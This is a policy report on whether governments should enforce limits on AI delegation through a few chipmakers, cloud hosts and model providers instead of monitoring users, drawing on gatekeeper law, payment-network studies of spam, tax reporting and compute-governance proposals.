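# Enforcing limits on AI use through a few providers instead of monitoring users

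## Limits on AI use and the firms that supply it

A government can enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI) against end users, the people and organizations that use AI systems, or it can place legal duties on the much smaller group of firms that supply those users. These firms are chipmakers, cloud hosts (which rent out computing power in their data centers) and model providers (which serve AI models to customers over the internet). Supporters of the second approach argue that most AI use depends on chokepoints, stages of supply that only a few firms control, and that a regulator can supervise a few dozen large companies more easily than millions of users. Critics answer that a company with a duty to prevent its customers' misconduct will end up monitoring them.

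The difficulty is clearest for limits on delegation, the practice of letting an AI system make or carry out a decision a person would otherwise make.

### Why anyone would limit delegation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers and taxpayers. Once AI systems do the work and make the decisions, that need fades, and so does people's influence. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms hand over decisions to AI that is faster and cheaper, and firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to those that don't. In the extreme case, they see a permanent loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

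This argument is theoretical, and how much keeping people in charge disadvantages a firm is still an open empirical question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But there are also more ordinary reasons to want a person involved in decisions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, describes how errors and prejudice in training data carry over into automated decisions on hiring, credit and criminal sentencing. Colorado's legislature passed a law against such discrimination in 2024, then postponed it.

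Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies but are lukewarm about it. They argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that limits work much less well when adoption is patchy. They have countries in mind, but the same logic applies to firms. Suppose 200 lenders agree that a person will review every loan, which adds to each lender's salary bill and delays each loan by a day. Little changes if one small lender drops the practice, but if 80 do, they can undercut the others and draw borrowers away. The remaining 120 then have to choose between their promise and their market share. A pledge by the biggest firms therefore won't hold for long by itself. Someone has to reach, or at least deter, a large number of firms that each matter very little.

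The example rule, invented here for illustration, bars an organization from letting an AI system decide on hiring, lending or purchasing unless a named person has reviewed the decision. Organizations with fewer than 50 staff are exempt. Lawyers call this a de minimis exemption, a provision that frees actors or activities below a stated size from a duty. The example rule is not the law anywhere, and it is cruder than a real statute would be. A drafter would have to settle, for instance, whether software that ranks 400 applicants and shows a manager the top ten has "decided" on the other 390. For the rule to have any force, that has to count as a decision.

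### Monitoring end users directly

To enforce the example rule against, say, a retailer with 300 employees, an inspector would have to find out:

- whether the retailer really has 50 or more staff, counting its subsidiaries;
- whether it used an AI system for hiring, lending or purchasing at all;
- in which cases the system's output settled the matter;
- whether the named person looked at the case before the decision took effect, and did more than click a button.

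Inspectors can check the first point using payroll records. For the others, they would need access to software logs and case files, which contain CVs, bank statements and suppliers' quotes. Inspection would therefore expose information about many people who never used an AI system.

The volume of decisions is also a problem. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 organizations above the line, each making ten covered decisions a week, there would be 52 million decisions a year to check. An inspector who checks 20 files a day for 220 days a year can check 4,400, so checking every decision would take nearly 12,000 inspectors. Checking a random one percent sample would take about 120.

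On these assumptions, a firm that never reviews its decisions makes 520 unlawful ones a year and has about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping a one percent sample. A firm that skips review in ten cases a year has about a 90 percent chance. Inspectors could therefore catch wholesale violators by checking a small share of files, provided the files are accurate. That is a big condition, because a firm can easily add a manager's name to the log of a decision that no one reviewed. The Institute for Law & AI observes that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity, and forged logs make punishment less certain.

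Some means of direct enforcement already exist. According to the same primer, sector agencies such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can often apply their existing powers to AI. Rejected job applicants can also complain. Ordinary corporate purchasing has no obvious counterpart, since a supplier that loses a contract may never learn that software chose its rival.

The "high-tech panopticon", a philosophical thought experiment from 2019, takes the monitoring of individuals to its limit. It imagines a world in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to make that any individual could devastate a city. To stop every attempt, the state requires everyone to wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes suspicious scenes to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost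 about $140 per person per year, or less than one percent of global output to cover the whole world. The philosopher who proposed it was describing what near-perfect prevention would take, and acknowledged that such a system could protect despots and make people afraid to dissent.

The example rule does not require that. The same work distinguishes acts that are catastrophic one at a time from harms that build up from many small acts, as pollution does. For the second kind, the state can hold offenders to account afterwards and tolerate missing a few. Unreviewed loan decisions are of this kind, because one lender's lapse does little harm and the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe arises only when the practice becomes general. The example rule therefore needs broad but not total compliance, which is also why an exemption for small organizations is conceivable.

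### The supply chain, from chip to decision

Regulators can work through the retailer's suppliers instead of inspecting the retailer itself. A gatekeeper is a firm that can prevent others' misconduct by withholding a good or service, and that the law requires to do so. Firms throughout the supply chain behind a single hiring decision could fill that role.

The retailer buys its recruitment software from an application maker, a firm that turns AI into a product for a particular task (HireVue and Pymetrics are examples in employment screening). The software sends each job application to a model run by a model provider, which typically rents its servers from a cloud host. The servers contain specialized chips that one company designed and another fabricated, using machines from a third. If the retailer instead ran an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own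 hardware, the supply chain would no longer include the model provider or the cloud host.

Concentration is greatest in hardware. The Dutch company ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use to print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, according to the Institute for Law & AI. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including chips unrelated to AI, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

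Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depend on what is counted. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at 80–95%. The research group Epoch AI, which measures the total computing capacity of AI chips from all the major designers, puts it at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, which probably explains most of the gap. By either measure, a few companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of two scarce components, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A regulator tracking AI chips would therefore learn more by monitoring packaging and memory production than by monitoring the much larger output of silicon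 wafers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents suppliers' ability to refuse a sale as the main attraction of governing AI through hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers, who can withhold them.

Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity to Google and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined, though the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. By Epoch AI's figures, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta are major cloud hosts.

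The cloud market looks somewhat less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a market worth $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Together the three firms hold 61%, though the figures cover all cloud infrastructure, not just AI. Amazon's share had fallen three percentage points in a year, while ownership of AI chips has been growing more concentrated. SpaceX and the model developer Anthropic had also entered the cloud top ten for the first time, so a law that named the providers responsible for enforcement in 2024 would already need an update.

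Model providers are harder to measure. The closest proxy is the computing power they use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. Measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip, the estimates are: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and the figures include research and training as well as service to customers. The five developers total about 6.1 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Duties on these developers would therefore cover roughly 30% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share of end users is larger, since OpenAI alone serves around one billion people.

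Application makers outnumber model providers. They work in nearly every sector and range from the largest technology companies to small software houses, and no small group of them dominates. Their customers are more numerous still.

Under the example rule, a duty at each stage of the supply chain would often fall on the same company, since Google designs chips, owns more AI capacity than anyone else, rents it out, develops models and sells applications. The firms that are hardest to avoid also know less about how AI is used. TSMC is nearly impossible to avoid, but it doesn't know whether a chip will be used to rank job applicants or forecast the weather. A company that makes recruitment software knows that every output concerns a hire, but there are many such companies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, intervention near the start of the chain is generally blunt, while intervention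 near the end can be precise but needs someone to evaluate particular uses.

### Four kinds of duty

What a provider must learn about its users depends as much on the kind of duty it has as on its place in the supply chain. Four kinds of duty recur in proposals and existing law.

A design duty requires a firm to build its product so that it cannot do something, or does it only after a required step. Under one such duty in British gambling regulation, operators must show players recurring reminders of how long they have been playing, and players must acknowledge a reminder before they can add money. Under the example rule, recruitment software would hold back every rejection until a named person had opened the applicant's file and signed off. The reviewer's name and the file could stay on the retailer's system, and the software maker would need almost no information.

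The lock still can't distinguish a careful review from a reflexive click, and it can't distinguish a customer with 49 employees from one with 51 unless someone supplies the number. The maker could avoid the second problem by building the lock into every copy, but that would burden the small organizations that the exemption was meant to spare. The duty is harder to meet for the provider of a general-purpose model, because the same model writes birthday poems and screens job applicants. The provider would have to recognize a covered decision before locking it, which requires software that reads the request, even if no employee does.

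An identity duty requires a firm to know who its customers are. It usually takes the form of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, familiar from banking, in which the firm verifies a customer's identity, and often its ownership, before serving it. In the United States, efforts to impose such a duty on cloud hosts go back to a 2021 executive order. For the example rule, a model provider would check each business customer's legal name, headcount and parent company, since a firm of 400 people could otherwise present itself as ten firms of 40. The provider collects this modest amount of information once and then keeps it up to date. The information shows which customers the rule covers, but not whether anyone reviewed anything.

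A monitoring duty goes much further, because it obliges the firm to examine what customers do. A mild version could rely on the processor hours and energy use that cloud hosts already measure for billing, which show how much a customer computes but not the content. But a processor-hour spent on loan applications looks like any other, so these measurements can't be used to enforce the example rule. The model provider would have to sort through customers' requests, pick out those that amount to a hiring, lending or purchasing decision, and look for signs of human review. Its software, and sometimes its employees, would have to read highly sensitive material such as CVs and credit histories. Even when the customer has complied, the provider may well find no sign of the review, because it usually happens after the model has answered, in an office the provider can't see.

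The last kind, a reporting duty, requires the firm to tell the authorities about a customer, and is the only one of the four that by its nature moves information from a private firm to the government. It differs from laws like California's that make developers report their own safety incidents. A 2023 executive order, later repealed by the Trump administration, would have required American cloud hosts to notify the government when foreign customers used computing power above set thresholds. Under the example rule, a software maker might have to report any customer with 50 or more staff that had switched off the review step. The report could contain only a company name and a date, or it could include a bundle of case files. A provider can report only what it has learned through another duty or its own business, so a reporting duty gives the state very little when added to a design duty but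 could give it nearly everything when added to monitoring.

A sign-off lock in the recruitment software plus a headcount check would cover much of the example rule without anyone outside the retailer reading a CV. But this relies on application makers, who are many and easy to replace, so a retailer that dislikes the lock can look for a vendor without one. Moving the duty to model providers or cloud hosts makes it harder to escape, but a rule about particular decisions is then harder to apply without looking at what customers are doing. Sastry and colleagues, who favor using the hardware chokepoint in some form, warn that careless versions threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they advise excluding small-scale computing. The practical question is which duties to place on which firms, and how much lost privacy, expense and concentration of power to accept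 in return for compliance.

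## When a law should work through suppliers instead of users

Governments made suppliers enforce laws long before anyone proposed it for AI. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax office, banks report suspicious transfers, and websites remove pirated films when the owner complains. Some of these arrangements work much better than others, and lawyers still use a framework from the 1980s to explain why.

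### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), asked when the law should penalize someone who neither commits misconduct nor gains most from it, but could stop it. Typical candidates were the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) later applied to the internet:

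- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the market offers.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, who find a firm harder to deal with when it has to guard against a few bad ones.

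Gatekeepers differ in how much they need to know. Kraakman's "bouncer" needs to check only one fact, once, because it refuses to deal with anyone who fails a simple test, as a bar turns away people without proof of age. A "chaperone", such as a company's auditor, supervises a client over a long relationship, so it has to understand the client's business and keep up with it. A "whistleblower" reports to the authorities. Under the duties described above, an AI supplier with an identity duty is a bouncer, one with a monitoring duty is a chaperone, and one with a reporting duty is a whistleblower.

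A design duty doesn't fit any of these roles, and Zittrain treats it as a separate strategy. He credits the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig with the underlying theory that software limits what people can do, much as law does, and that governments can have the software changed.

Legislators sometimes choose a supplier that can deny people access and then expect it to supervise what they do. Zittrain's example is defamation on early online services. The operator of a bulletin board would have had to judge the truth of whatever thousands of strangers posted there, without the knowledge an auditor has of a client's accounts.

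### Unreachable wrongdoers and indifferent suppliers

Direct penalties have failed against email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought pills through a spam message and traced everyone involved in the sale. A network of hijacked computers had sent the message. The shop belonged to a sales organization based in Russia, its domain name led through a server in China to one in Brazil, and the payment page ran in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills came from Chennai, India. No single prosecutor could reach all of these people, and most of them were easy to replace.

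Copyright enforcement faced a similar problem. In 1997 the US Congress made it a crime to willfully distribute copyrighted works over networks, even without profit. According to Zittrain, copying did not fall back to its earlier level, because the funding and priority given to prosecutions did not increase to match.

The retailer with 300 employees that ignores the example rule, however, has an address, a bank account and a reputation, and a regulator can fine it. The difficulty is finding out what happened, and involving a supplier helps only if the supplier can find out at lower cost. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper rules in general are justified only if, together with penalties on those at fault, they deter more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are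 hard to establish. For the example rule, the alternative is the corps of about 120 inspectors checking a one percent sample.

Suppliers' own incentives to stop misconduct vary. Lefouili and Madio (2022) point out in *The economics of platform liability* that online platforms have some reason to stop misconduct even without liability, and they warn that stricter liability has unintended effects on prices and investment. The banks that served spammers had a reason to tolerate them, because processors that catered to high-risk merchants might charge 10% or more of revenue, while a low-risk shop could get card processing for under 2%. A model provider's incentives probably depend on the harm. Helping a customer commit fraud would embarrass it, but few people would blame it for an unreviewed purchase order, and a mandatory review step would reduce its sales.

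Badly drafted liability rules can also weaken existing incentives. In 1991 a US court excused the online service CompuServe from liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court wrongly believed that CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. Four years later another court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a newspaper publisher because it did screen. Together, the rulings gave operators a reason to stop screening. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996.

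### Few suppliers, and no easy substitute

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which of a spammer's suppliers would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software by the organization behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders and, with help from the bank that had issued their cards, identified which bank had collected the money for 76 of them.

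Only 13 banks handled the researchers' purchases, and three of them served more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam. (The 95% figure assumes that all shops of the same brand used the same bank, which repeat purchases largely confirmed.) Domain sales were also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar selling almost 40% of the domain names, but banks were harder to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and switch registrars easily, while a new merchant account took days or weeks and involved checks by the bank, the card network and often a payment processor. When the researchers continued ordering for another four months, they found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new.

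Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned against the conclusion in some press reports that closing three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules, with larger fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeits, and brand owners began to file complaints. An investigator would buy a counterfeit online, the card network would identify the merchant's bank from the transaction, and the bank would have to close the account or risk a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 networks of online pharmacies and 15 of pirated software shops through this campaign. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, of which 429 were processed, through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, so they could compare merchant accounts that had drawn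 a complaint with accounts that had gone out of use for other reasons.

| Next order after an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

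Complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks, but they did not put the pharmacies out of business. Pharmacies with a complaint were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop taking orders. Software sellers stopped about twice as often after a complaint. The percentages are shaky because that group had only 16 accounts, but other evidence also suggests that complaints shut software sellers down. In November 2011, one seller told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that all the software programs had closed.

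McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the software sellers and the pharmacies to how persistently each was pursued. A single large software manufacturer had pursued every seller and every replacement account, so no bank had any reason to take such a client. Complaints against the pharmacies were less consistent, and their business was larger and more profitable. Even for pharmacies, being forced to change banks was expensive. Banks typically held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

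The sellers adapted. Some removed the complaining manufacturer's products so it had no grounds to complain, but kept pirating other companies' products. Pharmacies began to offer generic drugs in place of Viagra and Cialis. Card networks require each merchant to have a code for its line of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy transactions had the correct code. After Visa began scrutinizing those codes, false ones such as "cosmetics" or "grocery stores" spread to about 70% of transactions within the last two months of the study.

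Sellers also tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or demanding a copy of their ID. These checks hurt the sellers too, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now completed. By 2016 the evasion had become more professional. In a conference talk, McCoy (2016) described rogue payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators and blocked their test purchases while letting real customers through.

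Sellers could not move their customers to another way of paying. Software shops tried PayPal and the cryptocurrency Bitcoin without success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found the same in the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and law enforcement disrupted vDOS's access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch.

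Whether Kraakman's condition about market alternatives is met depends on how motivated buyers are as well as how many suppliers there are. Casual buyers of cheap pills gave up when paying became inconvenient. A company that saves a salary by letting software reject job applicants has much more reason to put up with an unfamiliar vendor.

### What the supplier can see

A gatekeeper that can't recognize misconduct is useless, even if nobody can avoid it. The best evidence on this comes from taxation, where employers and banks tell the state what they have paid people. They are whistleblowers in Kraakman's sense, although they report on everyone without alleging misconduct.

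Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found an evasion rate of about 0.3% for income that someone else had reported and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer knew about. The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen employees letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income that people declared themselves but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

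Third parties report most Danish income to the tax authority, so overall evasion was only about 2%. The study's title asks whether taxpayers are unwilling or unable to cheat, and the results suggest they are mostly unable. Auditors miss some hidden income, however, so true evasion on self-declared income may be higher. The experiment also did not randomly assign which income third parties reported, so part of the gap in evasion between the two kinds of income may come from the type of work involved, such as cash jobs. Still, the US Internal Revenue Service estimates a similar gap, with people misreporting about 1% of wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from, and 55% of income with little or no outside reporting.

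Employers make good informants because they know exactly what wages they paid and would record them for their own accounts anyway. They also deduct wages as a business expense, so hiding a wage would cost them money. In a large firm, too many people see the payroll for a secret arrangement to last. Employers also don't have to judge anyone's intentions to report a wage.

Reporting can also shift cheating to figures that outsiders can't easily verify. In Ecuador, the tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue fell short of what their customers and card companies had reported. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in 2017 that the firms which amended their returns raised their declared revenue to match, but also raised their declared costs, which almost nobody outside the firm could verify, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. A headcount check under the example rule could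 have a similar effect, because a firm that could no longer understate its size would have a stronger reason to forge its review log.

### What detection costs when the supplier has to guess

Banks face a harder task under the rules against money laundering, because a transfer of drug money looks like any other transfer. The bank has to judge whether something is wrong from the pattern of payments and what it knows about the customer. If it suspects something is, a bank in the United States must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network without telling the customer.

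The network received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. It is hard to tell how many of them help anyone. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. Their software had raised about 16 million alerts that year, from which staff filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, investigators followed up on roughly one alert in 600.

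That understates the reports' usefulness, because police can search the database without telling the bank, and a report that looked pointless when it was filed may help complete a case months later. The Institute also has an interest in making the rules look wasteful. But Europol, the European Union's police agency, has no such interest, and it estimated in 2017 that EU authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

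The same 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion a year. That comes to $3,750 per suspicious activity report, although the money also paid for identity checks and other duties. Whether this is a "reasonable cost" in Kraakman's sense depends on how much laundering the system deters, which nobody has measured well.

More reports can even make the system worse. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of "crying wolf", higher fines for failing to report lead banks to report customers they barely suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. A model provider required to report unreviewed decisions would have the same reason to report every customer in recruitment.

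Banks drop some customers who cost more to monitor than they bring in. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that about 80% had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that drew heavier scrutiny under anti-money-laundering rules. Cash-heavy small businesses were among those affected. The survey could not show how many of the refused customers were honest, but the rules don't require a bank to find out before refusing them.

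### Why gatekeepers refuse too much

Suppose a model provider earns $500 a year from a business customer. If the customer breaks the example rule, there is a one in four chance that the regulator finds out and fines the provider $100,000, so a violator costs the provider $25,000 on average. The law doesn't penalize the provider for turning away an honest customer. The provider will therefore serve only customers whose chance of being a violator is below $500 / $25,000, or 2%, and will refuse a customer who is 97% likely to be honest.

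Now suppose that a violation does $25,000 of harm, so that the expected fine is exactly right as a measure of damage, and that an honest customer gets $3,000 a year of value from the service beyond what it pays. If p is the probability that the customer is a violator, the net benefit to everyone of serving that customer is

$500 + $3,000 × (1 − p) − $25,000 × p,

which is positive as long as p is below 12.5%. Everyone with a risk between 2% and 12.5% loses the service even though society would gain from their having it. Among 1,000 customers who each carry a 5% risk, the provider refuses all of them. That prevents 50 violations and $1.25 million of harm, and it destroys $3.35 million of value, mostly to the 950 customers who had done nothing wrong.

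The provider in this example refuses too many people even though the fine isn't too high, because it bears the whole loss from a missed violation but only a small part of the loss from a wrongful refusal. Zittrain cites a related argument by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that online gatekeepers would deter too much lawful activity if they were strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been. The advocacy group CDT argues in *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) that the threat of liability makes websites less willing to host what users post.

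One remedy is to make the provider pay for wrongful refusals too. If it owed $3,000 to each honest customer it turned away, its threshold would rise from 2% to 12.5%. But this works only if customers claim the money. If one wronged customer in ten did, the threshold would rise only to about 3.2%, and most of the excess refusals would remain.

American copyright law lets users contest the removal of material they post online, but few do. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website is safe from damages over what its users post if it promptly removes material after the copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the owner sues. A website loses very little by removing a lawful video but could be sued for keeping an unlawful one.

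For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search, and checked by hand whether each request was valid. In 4.2% of them, the material plainly wasn't the work that the sender claimed to own. Nearly a third raised some question about their validity, such as a possible fair use or a missing detail. Google rejected some requests, so these figures don't directly measure wrongful removals. But 4.2% of 108 million is about 4.5 million requests to remove the wrong material, and the website operators they interviewed described removing material in doubtful cases to avoid liability. The operators also said that users very rarely filed counter-notices to dispute removals. Many users find the process intimidating because they have to give their name and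 accept a court's jurisdiction.

A provider can also reduce its risk by checking customers more closely. In the example above, a check that reliably exposed violators would let the provider keep 95 of every 100 customers with a 5% risk. That is worth $475 per customer, so the provider will pay for any check that costs less. For a customer who brings in $100 a year, the limit is $95. The provider will probably inspect its large customers and turn the small ones away. A law that fines suppliers for the violations they miss can therefore lead to a good deal of monitoring, even if it doesn't mention monitoring.

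Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), describes how regulators in other industries already require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with other businesses, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that poor design creates "unaccountable authority".

### Violations that show in the transaction

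Suppliers enforced the law best in cases where the violation appeared in their own dealings with the customer. An employer's payroll entry records what the tax office needs to know. In the spam campaign, an investigator could prove the offense by making one purchase for a few tens of dollars, and the bank only had to close the account that received the money. By contrast, a launderer's bank sees a transfer that may or may not be criminal, depending on what happened elsewhere. Copyright is an intermediate case, because software can match a film to a copy of it but can't determine whether the user has a license.

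The example rule contains some of each. If the law requires a sign-off lock in recruitment software, an inspector can buy a copy, submit an invented applicant and check whether the software issues a rejection without sign-off, all without seeing a real applicant's file. Rogue vendors might learn to recognize inspectors, as the payment processors did, but they also have to advertise to companies that want to avoid the rule, and inspectors can read those advertisements. Headcount is nearly as easy to check, since employers already report their payrolls and the tax office could confirm to a vendor whether a company has 50 or more staff.

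A provider can rely much less on what customers say about themselves. If a model provider asked each customer whether it used the model for hiring, and a yes brought extra duties, many that did would presumably say they used it to summarize documents, just as pharmacies were passed off as grocery stores. Reading the requests wouldn't show whether hiring decisions were reviewed either, because the review happens outside the transaction. If the law fined the provider for unreviewed decisions anyway, the provider would have the same choices as the bank. It could drop customers in recruitment, or demand their review logs and trust that they weren't forged.

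Providers would be better placed to enforce other limits on AI. A ban on giving anyone instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, concerns text that the model provider's own system writes. A cloud host needs only its billing records and a know-your-customer (KYC) check to identify who has rented an unusually large amount of computing power.

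## What chipmakers and cloud hosts can see and stop

Chipmakers and cloud hosts sell computing power, so they keep good records of how much of it each customer gets. The US government relies on those records to keep China from getting advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 its rules have also covered Chinese companies that rent the chips in other countries. Export controls are easier to enforce than the example rule because they depend mostly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, and a supplier can usually find out both.

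### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power governable. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because anyone who knows the number and model of the chips can work out what they can do. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia holding large shares of their markets.

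Quantifiability matters most to a cloud host, because it lets the host estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, without seeing the model. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve something like 40% of the peak. The total is then

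10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 4.3 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

The repealed executive order of 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The host can tell from an invoice that the customer could not have reached that threshold, even if these chips had run without pause and used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

Sastry and colleagues also list reasons why such measurements become less useful. Better algorithms and chips reduce the cost of any given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops catching the models it was written for, and some specialized models are dangerous despite needing little computing power. They recommend periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies and controlling computing power only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. A model that could help design a biological weapon would probably meet that test, but an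 unreviewed loan decision would not, because a regulator can punish the lender afterwards.

### What a cloud host can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud hosts act as intermediaries between regulators and the companies that build and run the most advanced AI. They give the hosts four roles:

- As securers, hosts protect models, training data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
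- As record keepers, they store high-level information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities, some of their activities, and some of what they have told the regulator about their AI systems.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off service to customers who break the rules.

Airlines do much the same when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. AI companies presumably want their host to protect their models, but record keeping and verification can lead the host to cut off their service, so some will try to get around these checks. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities separately, so a host could keep records for years and hand them over only when a law required it.

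The proposal targets a small group of customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It excludes services that offer access to a ready-made model, which this report assigns to model providers. It includes companies that run AI in their own data centers, since Google or Meta could otherwise escape the rules by not counting itself as a customer. In those companies, however, the cloud division would check on its own colleagues.

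A cloud host knows the name on a customer's contract, where the payments come from, how many chips the customer uses and how long they run. It can also measure how much data passes between the chips and how much power they draw, all without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to recognize some kinds of work, including training a very large model.

Training a large AI model uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. The chips exchange results after every step, so traffic between them is heavy and regular, and power use stays high day and night. Chips that serve a finished model to the public usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with customers' working hours.

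Training a model and running it for users have become harder to tell apart since 2024. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of this training consists of generating text, which is also what a model does when it serves the public. A customer can also disguise a training run by splitting it between two hosts or filling quiet periods with pointless arithmetic. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues, includes separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, because an operator that wants to cheat could falsify measurements made by its own software.

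Total computing power is probably the hardest of these signals to fake. A customer can disguise training as something else, but training a huge model still takes a huge number of chip-hours. Splitting the work among several hosts hides the total from each of them, but not from a regulator that collects records from all of them.

None of this shows what a model is for. According to Heim and colleagues, a host can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They suggest "confidential computing" could eventually help. This hardware keeps data encrypted even during processing and can certify which program ran, so a customer could prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest. For the example rule, however, a certificate that a particular program ran would not show whether a manager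 had opened an applicant's file.

### Identity checks for computing power

For many years, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. The law firm Wiley traces this position to January 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this advice in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

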